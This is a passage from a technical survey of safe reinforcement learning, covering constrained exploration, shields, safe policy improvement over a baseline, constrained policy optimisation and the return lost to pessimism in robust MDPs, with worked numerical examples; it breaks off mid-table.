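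As long as there was some constraint, lower safety levels led to more exploration. The Mars figures come from one area, but Moldovan and Abbeel also found that safety constraints increased the share of squares explored in randomly generated grids. In an ergodic environment, the constraint would rule nothing out, so it would not increase exploration.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

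Later work mostly drops the requirement that the agent be able to return to a home state, and instead limits the expected cost of every policy used in training. The agent values rewards optimistically, using the best case consistent with the data, so it either earns a high reward or learns that its estimate was too high. It judges costs by their worst case, because optimism about costs would lead it to try dangerous actions to find out whether they are dangerous.

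*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) does without this asymmetry and uses optimistic estimates of both quantities. This always keeps the optimal policy among the allowed ones, but it also admits policies that break the budget. Over $K$ episodes, the bounds on total violation and on regret (the total reward lost compared with always using the optimal policy) both grow in proportion to $\sqrt K$.

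*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that keeps the regret at order $\sqrt K$ and removes the violations, for problems with finitely many states and actions. The agent must know one policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the budget $d$. It follows that policy until its pessimistic cost falls below $(d+c_0)/2$. After that, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic return among all those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. With high probability, no policy it uses exceeds the budget.

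Suppose a problem has 10 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps, a budget of 2 and a known policy with a cost of 1. For 95% confidence over a billion episodes, the agent has to repeat the known policy for about 140 million episodes before it may try anything else, even if that policy always visits the same states. The theorem's regret grows at the right rate, but its constants are impractical even for a problem this small.

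A second algorithm from the paper is for an agent that is given an achievable cost below the budget but no policy that achieves it. The algorithm keeps the total violation below a fixed number, however long the agent trains. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because episodes below the budget can offset episodes above it in the total.

### Gaussian-process models

With continuous states, the agent needs a model that generalises from one state to others. A Gaussian process predicts the next state for every state and action, with a margin of error that shrinks near recorded data. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that dynamics and costs change smoothly, and that the complexity of the true dynamics, measured by a norm, has a known upper limit. With high probability, the true dynamics then stay within the margins for all states and actions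 in all episodes. The agent also needs at least one safe policy to start from.

ActSafe explores for a fixed number of episodes before it maximises reward. During exploration it ignores the task and considers only policies whose worst-case cost meets the budget, picking the one that visits the states where the model is most uncertain. This matters because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that only maximises reward may never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe.

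The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every episode's policy has an expected cost within the budget. It also guarantees that the final policy is near-optimal, but only among the policies the agent can reach by expanding the safe set step by step. The number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows with at least the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

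ActSafe incurred no cost during training on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that relied on the mean prediction incurred costs but ended with a higher reward.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, and the proof no longer applies. An untrained network can't predict what is safe, so the agent first collects 200,000 steps of data during which violations aren't counted. After that, ActSafe still broke constraints sometimes, but far less than its competitors. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, the method of *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022). LAMBDA also samples several models, and uses the most favourable one to estimate reward and the least favourable to estimate cost.

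### Constraints on many sampled models

ActSafe's theory needs the worst cost over infinitely many models, which its practical version only approximates. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the infinite set with $M$ models drawn at random from the Gaussian process before training. As data arrive, the algorithm clips each model to the current margins of error. A policy is allowed only if it meets a tightened budget in all $M$ models:

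$$C(\pi,f^m)\ \le\ d-\zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{n}\,T^2\,c_{\max}}{\sigma_w}\qquad\text{for }m=1,\dots,M$$

$n$ is the number of state dimensions, $T$ the episode length, $c_{\max}$ the highest cost of a step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the noise. If $M$ is large enough, at least one sampled model is very probably within $\zeta$ of the true model in every dimension. The subtracted amount covers the remaining difference in cost, so a policy that passes in all the sampled models is safe in reality too.

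The method also treats exploration as a constraint. The policy must pass through states with at least a set amount of uncertainty, and otherwise it maximises reward under the mean model. When no safe policy can meet the exploration requirement, the agent has learned enough and stops. The theorems guarantee that, with high probability, every policy used in training meets the budget, and that the final policy is nearly as good as any policy connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies. They assume that some policy is safe by a margin in every initially plausible model.

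The theorem requires a very large number of models. With four dimensions, 100 steps, a highest step cost of 1, noise of 0.1 and an initial safety margin of 1, $\zeta$ must be below 0.000005. Even if $\zeta$ were large enough for a random function to stay within it 0.7% of the time, the theorem would require about four trillion models for four dimensions and a complexity limit of 2. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

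In the pendulum and cart tests, the method met the constraint in every training episode, while a version that applied the constraint only to the mean model broke it in both tasks. The method was then used to train a real remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle, using recordings of earlier drives and an ensemble of networks. Over three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit.

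### An adversary in the dynamics

Other drivers react to a merging car, so a fixed uncertainty set describes them poorly. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) adds an opponent whose actions, together with the agent's, affect the next state. Its algorithm, RHC-UCRL, subtracts a large penalty for any excess over the budget. The algorithm assumes smooth dynamics and policies, and a learned model with valid margins of error.

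Unusually, RHC-UCRL chooses the agent's policy using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, and uses pessimistic estimates only to choose the opponent's policy. The agent may therefore exceed the cost budget while it learns. The average violation per episode provably tends to zero, and safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones in this average. But the bound contains a factor $C^H$ for episodes of $H$ steps. If the dynamics neither amplify nor damp differences between states, $C$ is at least 2, so the factor exceeds $10^{15}$ for episodes of 50 steps.

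In a cart-and-pole test with a cost budget of 30, RHC-UCRL stayed within the budget and approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes. The only baseline was an unconstrained version, which exceeded the budget from about episode 1,000. The test shows that the penalty works, but not how RHC-UCRL compares with other safe methods.

### A fallback policy

An agent with a safe policy in reserve can try something better and switch back in time. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, build their algorithm SOOPER on this idea. At step $t$, let $c_{<t}$ be the discounted cost so far, and let $Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ be a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action $a_t$ and then follows the reserve policy. The agent takes the new policy's action only if

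$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Otherwise the reserve policy acts. In the learned model, a simulated run ends when the reserve policy would take over, with a final reward equal to a lower bound on what that policy would still earn. The new policy thus learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can do better safely. The assumptions resemble ActSafe's, but the reserve policy's cost must also be no higher than the optimal policy's from every state.

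The published theorem bounds the expected cost of every episode by the budget, with high probability. This holds if outcomes are deterministic, but the rule doesn't ensure it if they are random, because the test counts the costs that have occurred and not the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose a robot has a 0.04 probability of falling each time it crosses a bridge, a fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.05. The first crossing passes the test. If the robot gets across, its cost so far is still zero, so the next crossing passes too. Over ten crossings, the probability of a fall is 0.34, even if the robot's model is perfect. Gaussian noise, which the theorem assumes, can have the same effect.

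Even so, SOOPER met the constraints throughout training on five simulated tasks in which the reserve policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. On a real race car, it roughly doubled the reserve policy's reward over five runs without exceeding the cost limit.

### Shields from learned intervals

A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build one that accounts for risks already taken. They estimate an interval for each transition probability with the Clopper–Pearson bound, and give the agent a violation budget, the probability of failure it may still incur. Before each action, the shield divides the current budget among the possible next states. It must give any failed state a share of 1, and the probability-weighted average of the shares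 must not exceed the budget, even under the worst transition probabilities the intervals allow.

On the same bridge with a limit of 0.05, the first crossing carries a 0.04 risk of a fall, which leaves 0.01. The robot crosses safely with probability 0.96, so the risk allowed from the next state is at most $0.01/0.96\approx0.0104$. This is too little for the robot to cross again with certainty, but it can cross with probability 0.26, which keeps its total risk at 0.05.

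If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield allows keeps the failure probability within the limit, both during and after training. Under mild conditions, the shield also allows every policy that is safe for all models in the intervals, so it is no more cautious than the intervals require. Before training, the agent needs samples of every state-action pair, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take from a simulator. It must also know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition.

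They tested the shield on three small environments, each in two variants, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per pair. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. When one existed, it met the required safety level, and as the samples increased, its rewards approached those of a shield built from the true model. A shield built from plain estimates often fell below the required level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each measurement used only 15 episodes and three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a failure would leave a 95% upper bound of 6.4% on the failure probability, so the theorem is better evidence for safety.

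An agent without a simulator has to learn the intervals while it explores. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, and it updates its shield during training. The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for a set number of steps with high enough probability. To keep the computation manageable, the shield does not count risks already taken, so the risk from repeated bridge crossings can again add up.

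The width of the intervals affects what the agent can learn. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, so the agent can't collect the data that would narrow the interval. If the true probability is 10%, the agent may never find out. An optimistic shield uses the 10% and lets the agent try the action, at a risk that may be well above the limit.

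## How can a policy in use be changed without making it worse?

A company or hospital considering a learned policy usually has a policy in use already, and wants to know whether the new one would do better than this baseline. A lower bound on the new policy's return is a poor way to find out. Suppose a delivery robot's route crosses a courtyard, and the data put the value of the crossing between 0 and 10, with a best estimate of 5. A new policy crosses the same courtyard and then takes a shortcut that is certain to add 1, so its worst-case return is 1. A planner that compares this with the baseline's estimated return of 5 rejects the new policy, although it earns exactly 1 more than the baseline under every model consistent with the data.

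The uncertainty about the courtyard affects both policies equally, so it cancels if the planner compares them within each model. Safe policy improvement seeks a policy $\pi$ with $J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_B)-\zeta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\pi_B$ is the baseline and $\zeta$ is a loss the designer will accept.

### Robust baseline regret

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, make the difference itself the objective:

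$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \big[J(\pi,P)-J(\pi_B,P)\big]$$

The baseline scores zero in every model, so the maximum score is never negative. If the true model is in the set $\mathcal P$, the chosen policy earns at least as much as the baseline, with $\zeta=0$. In the courtyard example, the new policy scores 1. A stricter test would require the new policy's worst case to beat the baseline's best case. In the example these are 1 and 10, so the new policy would fail, but the baseline would also fail if compared with itself.

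The solution tends to keep the baseline's behaviour where there is little data. If an action has few samples, the uncertainty set includes models in which it leads to much worse results than the baseline's action. Switching to it could make the new policy's return lower than the baseline's, while keeping the baseline's action adds no such risk.

The best policy may have to randomise. In an example from the paper, the baseline has a return of 2 in the first model and 1 in the second. One alternative returns 3 and 1, and another returns 2 and 2. Neither guarantees an improvement, because each gains 1 in one model and nothing in the other. Choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 in either model.

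Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when the new policy is fixed and the set is rectangular by state and action. The opponent's goal is to lower the new policy's return and raise the baseline's, but it has to use one model for both. Its best choice in a state depends on how often each policy visits that state, which depends on the opponent's choices in other states, so it can't choose for each state separately. In the proof, the opponent's choices assign true or false to the variables of a logical formula. One policy's return shows whether the assignment satisfies the formula, and the other's shows whether each variable has the same value wherever it appears.

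The problem becomes easy if the designer knows the transitions of the baseline's actions exactly. $J(\pi_B,P)$ is then the same in every model, which leaves an ordinary robust MDP. The paper's practical algorithm assumes this by setting the error to zero for every action the baseline takes. It fixes the value of the courtyard at 5 for both policies and accepts the shortcut. The assumption is reasonable if the baseline has produced plenty of data, but the safety guarantee no longer holds if the baseline's transitions are poorly estimated.

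Petrik and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid that models how customers interact with a website. With few samples, it improved on the baseline much more than the other methods did, whereas planning with the nominal model could do much worse than the baseline. In a second test, the agent used a battery to trade energy. Because the battery's physics were known, the agent had to estimate transitions between only 10 price states instead of transitions for 1,000 state-action pairs. The algorithm did best in most cases, though each result averages only five runs.

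### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that if the baseline sometimes tried every action, all of the algorithm's errors would be zero and it would simply rely on the nominal model. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. The policy gives the rest of the probability to whichever well-observed action has the highest value in the nominal model.

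Suppose the baseline turns left at a junction with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3 and goes straight on with probability 0.2. The threshold is 10, and the data contain only three cases of going straight on, so the new policy keeps that probability at 0.2 and puts the other 0.8 on the better of the two turns. The planner repeats this step for all states, re-evaluating the policy each time, until the policy stops changing. This takes hardly more computation than ordinary planning.

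The theorem allows a loss of

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-\big[J(\pi,\hat P)-J(\pi_B,\hat P)\big]$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The bracket is the gain that the nominal model $\hat P$ predicts. A higher threshold reduces the first term but leaves fewer actions that the planner may change.

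Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid where the baseline earns 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. Planning with the nominal model sometimes gave disastrous policies even from large datasets, because the baseline rarely took some actions and the planner chose them based on one or two lucky outcomes. Maximising the worst-case return did even worse, producing policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were most plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline except with the smallest datasets and a low threshold.

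In randomly generated problems, the value of this caution depended on the baseline. When the baseline was poor, planning with the nominal model improved on it safely, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was close to optimal, only SPIBB and a variant of it were safe in the worst 1% of runs. The variant is allowed to choose rarely seen actions less often than the baseline does. It has no guarantee but usually did better than SPIBB, since actions that a sensible baseline avoids tend to be bad.

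Two extensions relax the method's requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on policy change that is tighter where uncertainty is greater. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves guarantees for a baseline that the designer knows only from its recorded actions, such as the decisions of doctors or farmers.

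### How many samples the guarantee needs

The grid experiments used thresholds between 5 and 20. With 25 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$, 95% confidence and a threshold of 20, the first term of the allowed loss is about 128, although no return on the grid can exceed 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at these settings, and the evidence for safety comes from the experiments.

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, reduce the number of samples required by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. For a robot that can end up at the door, in the corridor or stuck, the questions are whether it reached the door and, if not, whether it stopped in the corridor. Each question has only two answers, so the factor $2^{|S|}$ disappears from the logarithm. The number of samples then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion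 to it. The table gives the number of samples their formulas require for each state-action pair the planner may change, with four actions, returns no larger than 1, $\gamma=0.95$, 90% confidence and an allowed loss of 0.1.

| States | Original SPIBB bound | Yes-or-no bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |

A Bayesian version of the bound requires even fewer samples, but with 100 states it still needs over 10 million per state-action pair, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

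Knowledge about the environment can help more than a better inequality. On a frozen lake, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere, so each step provides evidence about the whole lake. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the samples of all state-action pairs known to share their probabilities. Without using any data, they also discard every action whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst. Each technique reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100 in some of their five test problems and had no effect in others.

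Pooling also spreads mistakes, because one wrong estimate now distorts the plan in many states. In three of the problems, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and pooling widened the gap. Engelen and colleagues note that all these losses were within the allowed $\zeta$, but this was a weak test because $\zeta$ was so large. At a threshold of 200, it was about 2,895 in a taxi problem and 41 in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in the game cut $\zeta$ to 19 and largely removed the bad runs. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the data needed per state-action pair as substantial, and treats SPIBB with a hand-picked threshold as the practical alternative.

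### Testing a new policy without a model

A designer can also estimate the new policy's return directly from runs of the baseline. Let $R$ be the return of a run of $T$ steps, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its importance-weighted return is

$$X=R\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_B(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and no model is needed. The average of $X$ is exactly $J(\pi)$ if the baseline has some chance of taking each action that the new policy might take. Otherwise, the average is too low, which errs on the safe side.

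The difficulty is high variance, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose the baseline picks between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy picks them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared ratio is 1.04 per step, so the variance of the weight over $T$ steps is $1.04^T-1$. This is 1.2 for 20 steps, about 50 for 100 steps and over 300 million for 500 steps. If the new policy always picks the same action, the weight of a 20-step run is about a million with probability of about one in a million, and zero otherwise. Laroche and colleagues cite a result by Guo and coauthors that the data such methods need grow exponentially with the length of the task.

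Thomas and colleagues limit the damage by capping each weighted return at a number $c$. With $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$, a mean of $\bar Y$ and a sample variance of $s^2$, their lower bound from $n$ runs is

$$L=\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Capping can only lower the mean, so the bound remains valid. A low cap discards some of the real return, but a high cap increases the last term of the bound. The method chooses the cap $c$ using a twentieth of the runs and computes the bound on the rest, because tuning the cap on the same runs could make the bound too high. In a toy driving problem where weights can exceed a billion, the best cap was around 100.

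*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas and colleagues, uses this bound to decide whether to replace a policy. The procedure chooses one candidate using a fifth of the runs, then computes $L$ for that candidate on the rest. If $L$ reaches a required return, which the designer can set to the baseline's estimated return, the procedure outputs the candidate. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use.

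On the driving problem, this took 900 runs to find an improvement, or 400 when cross-validation limited how far the candidate could differ from the baseline. The inequality can be replaced with a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty of an average by resampling the data. As few as 50 runs were then enough when the agent kept collecting data with its improved policies. The bootstrap's error rate can exceed $\delta$ in theory, but no method wrongly accepted a policy in more than 0.6% of trials.

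The risk adds up when the designer repeats the procedure. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) stated that the chance of at least one bad update over $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$, but its errata (Thomas, 2017) correct this to $k\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound for ten rounds is 50%, not 10%.

Comparing a lower bound on the new policy's return with the baseline's estimated return also repeats the mistake of the courtyard example. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) instead computes a lower bound on the improvement. Its learned policy can abstain, in which case the baseline policy is used, and the method tests the combined policy on held-out data. Bounding the improvement helps because it can be written as the average of $(w-1)R$, where $w$ is the importance weight. Any run in which the two policies give the recorded actions the same probabilities has $w=1$ and adds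 no noise, however uncertain its return.

Holding back data for a test leaves less for the search, which is a problem when data are scarce. *SNPL* (2025) uses the same data for both, and adds random noise to the selection so that the shortlist of policies depends only weakly on the particular data. It then corrects the confidence bounds for the remaining dependence, and returns the baseline if no policy passes.

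### Trust regions and constrained policy optimisation

An agent that can run each new policy may prefer many small changes to one large one. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected gain from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$ again. As with the two models in the simulation lemma, we can switch from $\pi$ to a new policy $\pi'$ one step at a time. Extending $\pi'$ to step $t$ changes the expected return by $\gamma^t$ times the expected advantage at that step, and adding up these changes gives the performance difference lemma:

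$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The expectation is over states that $\pi'$ visits, but the agent has only data from $\pi$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bound the error from using the old states:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)(s)\big]$$

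Here $d_\pi$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in each state, $D_{TV}$ is the total-variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest expected advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. The same argument with costs gives an upper bound on $C(\pi')$, with the divergence term added instead of subtracted.

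Both sides are zero when $\pi'=\pi$. An agent that starts within its budget, maximises this lower bound and keeps the upper bound on cost within the budget can therefore never lose return or break the budget on average. But *Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that the divergence penalty is steep when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so the steps might be very small. The practical algorithm, CPO, drops the penalty and instead keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies below a radius $\delta$ (here a distance, not an error probability). This allows the cost to exceed the budget by up to

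$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the counterpart of $\varepsilon$ for costs. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_C=0.1$, this is 140, while a cost of at most 1 per step can't add up to more than 100. Keeping the overrun below 1 with the same $\varepsilon_C$ would take a radius about 20,000 times smaller.

Even this loose bound assumes that the agent solves each update exactly with correct advantages. In practice, the agent estimates the advantages from a finite sample. As *TRC* (2023) describes, CPO also replaces the return and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent extension of CPO, explains that the return estimates used in such updates match the true return and its gradient at the current policy, so they are accurate only for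 small policy changes. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) concludes that trust region policy optimisation, the unconstrained method behind CPO, "cannot be considered safe".

Following the theory strictly is hardly practical either. Thomas and colleagues tried conservative policy iteration, a 2002 precursor to these methods that mixes a little of a better policy into the current one at each update. On a four-by-four grid, it needed more runs to justify a single change than their whole experiment contained.

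CPO takes its data from the real environment, so it doesn't address errors in a learned model. Robust constrained policy optimisation adapts the same kind of update to worst cases over a set of models. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2019) estimates the gain from a policy change in an ensemble of learned models and subtracts $\alpha$ times the estimate's uncertainty. The penalty at each step is proportional to $|\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)-1|$, so it is zero wherever the policy stays the same, and the agent makes large changes only where the models agree. If the estimated gain had a normal distribution with the right spread, a positive value after the penalty with $\alpha=1.645$ would mean a 95% chance of improvement, but the real chance is lower when the models share a mistake.

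## How much return does pessimism cost?

Planning for the worst model can reduce return in three ways. If the nominal model turns out to be right, the agent gets less return than it could have. It may also miss good options because it never tries them. And if the uncertainty set is large enough, no policy meets the safety limits in every model, so the planning problem has no solution.

### Three kinds of loss

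The first loss is the easiest to measure. Let $\pi_N$ be the best policy for the nominal model $\hat P$, and $\pi_R$ the policy with the best worst case. If the nominal model is right, choosing $\pi_R$ over $\pi_N$ lowers the expected return by $J(\pi_N,\hat P)-J(\pi_R,\hat P)$. In exchange, it raises the worst-case return.

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) computed these figures in *Robust Markov Decision Process* for a machine that wears out unless its operator repairs it. Their uncertainty set is rectangular by state and limits the error in each transition probability. They scale returns so that the nominal policy has a return of 100 in the nominal model.

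| Largest error | Cautious policy, nominal model | Cautious policy, worst case | Nominal policy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.28 | 91.90 | 91.74 |
| 0.07 | 98.53 | 89.09 | 88.56 |
| 0.09 | 97.81 | 86.62 | 85.46 |

With the largest set, the cautious policy gives up 2.19 to gain 1.16 in the worst case. Over 10,000 random models with errors of at most 0.09, the nominal policy averaged 97.6 and the cautious one 95.8. Caution is worthwhile here only if something close to the worst case is likely. It helps far more in other problems. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) constructs a problem with only two models in which the nominal policy's worst-case return is lower than the robust policy's by an amount of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same order as the largest possible return.

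*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates the second loss with a bandit problem. An agent makes 100 choices between two levers. The first pays 1 half the time, and the data contain no pulls of the second. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always pulls the first lever. If the second pays 90% of the time, the agent earns 40 less on average than it would by always pulling the second. If the second pays 10% of the time, an agent that tries it ten times and then keeps the better lever would lose only about 4.

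Measuring this loss requires comparing the pessimistic agent with agents that explore more freely, as in the Mars simulation, because the recordings don't include the returns of untried actions.

To illustrate the third loss, suppose a robot has to complete ten steps. The estimated chance of failure is 2% at each step, but the data are consistent with up to 5%. The probability that the robot fails during the task is $1-0.98^{10}\approx0.18$ at the estimate and $1-0.95^{10}\approx0.40$ in the worst case. If the limit on this probability is 0.25, the task is acceptable at the estimate but not in the worst case. If there is also no other way to do the task, no policy is feasible under the worst-case constraint.

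The size of this problem is the gap between the budget, here 0.25, and the lowest budget that some policy can meet in every model, $\min_\pi\max_{P\in\mathcal P}C(\pi,P)$, here 0.40. To close the gap with data alone, the designer would have to lower the bound on each step's failure chance from 5% to about 2.8%. Margins of error shrink roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so this would take about 13 times as much data. Otherwise the designer has to accept a higher budget or a lower confidence level, or leave the robot switched off.

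### Plotting return against violation

To choose how cautious a policy should be, a designer can solve the problem for several set sizes or penalty weights and plot each policy's return against its violation of the limit. The designer must test all the policies on the same models, because testing each one only on models from its own set would make the tests easier for policies planned with small sets. The plot should also show gaps at set sizes for which no policy is feasible.

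The robot again chooses between the bridge (worth 10, or 0 after a fall) and the road (worth 6), but now the estimated probability of falling on the bridge is 0.05 and the overall probability of a fall is limited to 0.05. The planner adds a margin $m$ to the estimate and crosses the bridge with the highest probability the limit allows, $0.05/(0.05+m)$.

| Margin | Crossing probability | Return if the estimate is right | Chance of a fall if the bridge's true risk is 0.15 |
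|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.50 | 0.150 |
| 0.025 | 0.67 | 8.33 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 7.75 | 0.075 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 7.17 | 0.050 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 6.70 | 0.030 |

Each reduction of 0.01 in the chance of a fall lowers return by about 0.23. If 0.15 is the highest plausible risk, a margin of 0.10 is enough to stay within the limit, and doubling the margin lowers return by another 0.47 without preventing any more violations. Most published experiments report only one combination of risk and return per method, so they don't show whether a method is better or just at a different point on the same risk-return curve.

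### When everything goes wrong at once

The survival probability of 0.60 assumes that all ten steps are at their worst, which a rectangular set allows because each step can vary independently. If only two steps can be at their worst, the robot survives with probability $0.98^8\times0.95^2\approx0.77$, which meets the limit that made the task infeasible under the rectangular set.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, build sets of this kind. At most $D$ states may deviate from the nominal model. With $D=0$ this is ordinary planning, and with $D$ equal to the number of states it is the rectangular worst case. If each state $s$ deviates independently with probability $\alpha_s$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number of deviations is at most

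$$\sum_s\alpha_s+\frac13\ln\frac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\sum_s\alpha_s}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right)$$

For ten steps that each deviate with probability 0.05, and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 3.5. Allowing for three deviations gives a survival probability of 0.74. Two are enough under the exact binomial calculation. The guarantee depends on the steps deviating independently. If a worn wheel raises the risk at every step, the right figure is 0.60.

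Finding the best policy is NP-hard when the deviating states are fixed in advance, although it is easy if only the rewards are uncertain. Mannor and colleagues also solve a version in which the opponent chooses as the episode unfolds and the agent sees each deviation after it happens. The planner adds the number of deviations still allowed, $d$, to the state:

$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\Big\{q_t(s,a,\hat P,d),\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_s}q_t(s,a,p,d-1)\Big\}$$

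Here $q_t(s,a,p,d)$ is the reward plus the expected value of the next state under transition probabilities $p$, with $d$ deviations left. When $d=0$, only the first term remains.

Grand-Clément points out that this assumption changes the problem, because an agent normally sees only the next state, not the probabilities behind it. The assumption is reasonable when a deviation is obvious, like a storm on a helicopter's route. In a simulation by Mannor and colleagues, a shop orders stock for 100 days, and on some days a rush of customers arrives. A policy that allowed for about the expected number of rushes did nearly as well as one designed with knowledge of how likely rushes were. Policies that allowed for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse.

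Some sets that link states don't reduce the caution. Goyal and Grand-Clément also tried a set in which all the transition distributions are mixtures of a few uncertain factors. With errors of up to 0.09, the worst case for the machine rose from 86.62 to 90.04, and the robust policy was the same as the nominal one. But Grand-Clément has since proved that such a set has the same worst case as its rectangular extension whenever rewards don't depend on the next state, as in the machine problem. So the milder worst case must come from how the two sets limit errors, not from the links between states.

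*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) similarly concludes that the non-rectangular sets dynamic programming can handle give no substantively different assessment of a policy than rectangular ones. This is awkward because the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular, as *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes.

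### Softer objectives

Several policies can share the best worst-case return but earn different returns in other models. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) choose the one that does best when the model is not fully adversarial, which can improve return without lowering the worst-case return.

Other methods give up part of the guarantee. Suppose a robot can take three routes and has a posterior over three models of the ground: firm (probability 0.90), slippery (0.07) and very slippery (0.03).

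| Route | Return on firm, slippery and very slippery ground | Worst case | 5th percentile | Average over the worst 5% | 60% firm, 40% worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Medium | 8, 7, 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 2 |
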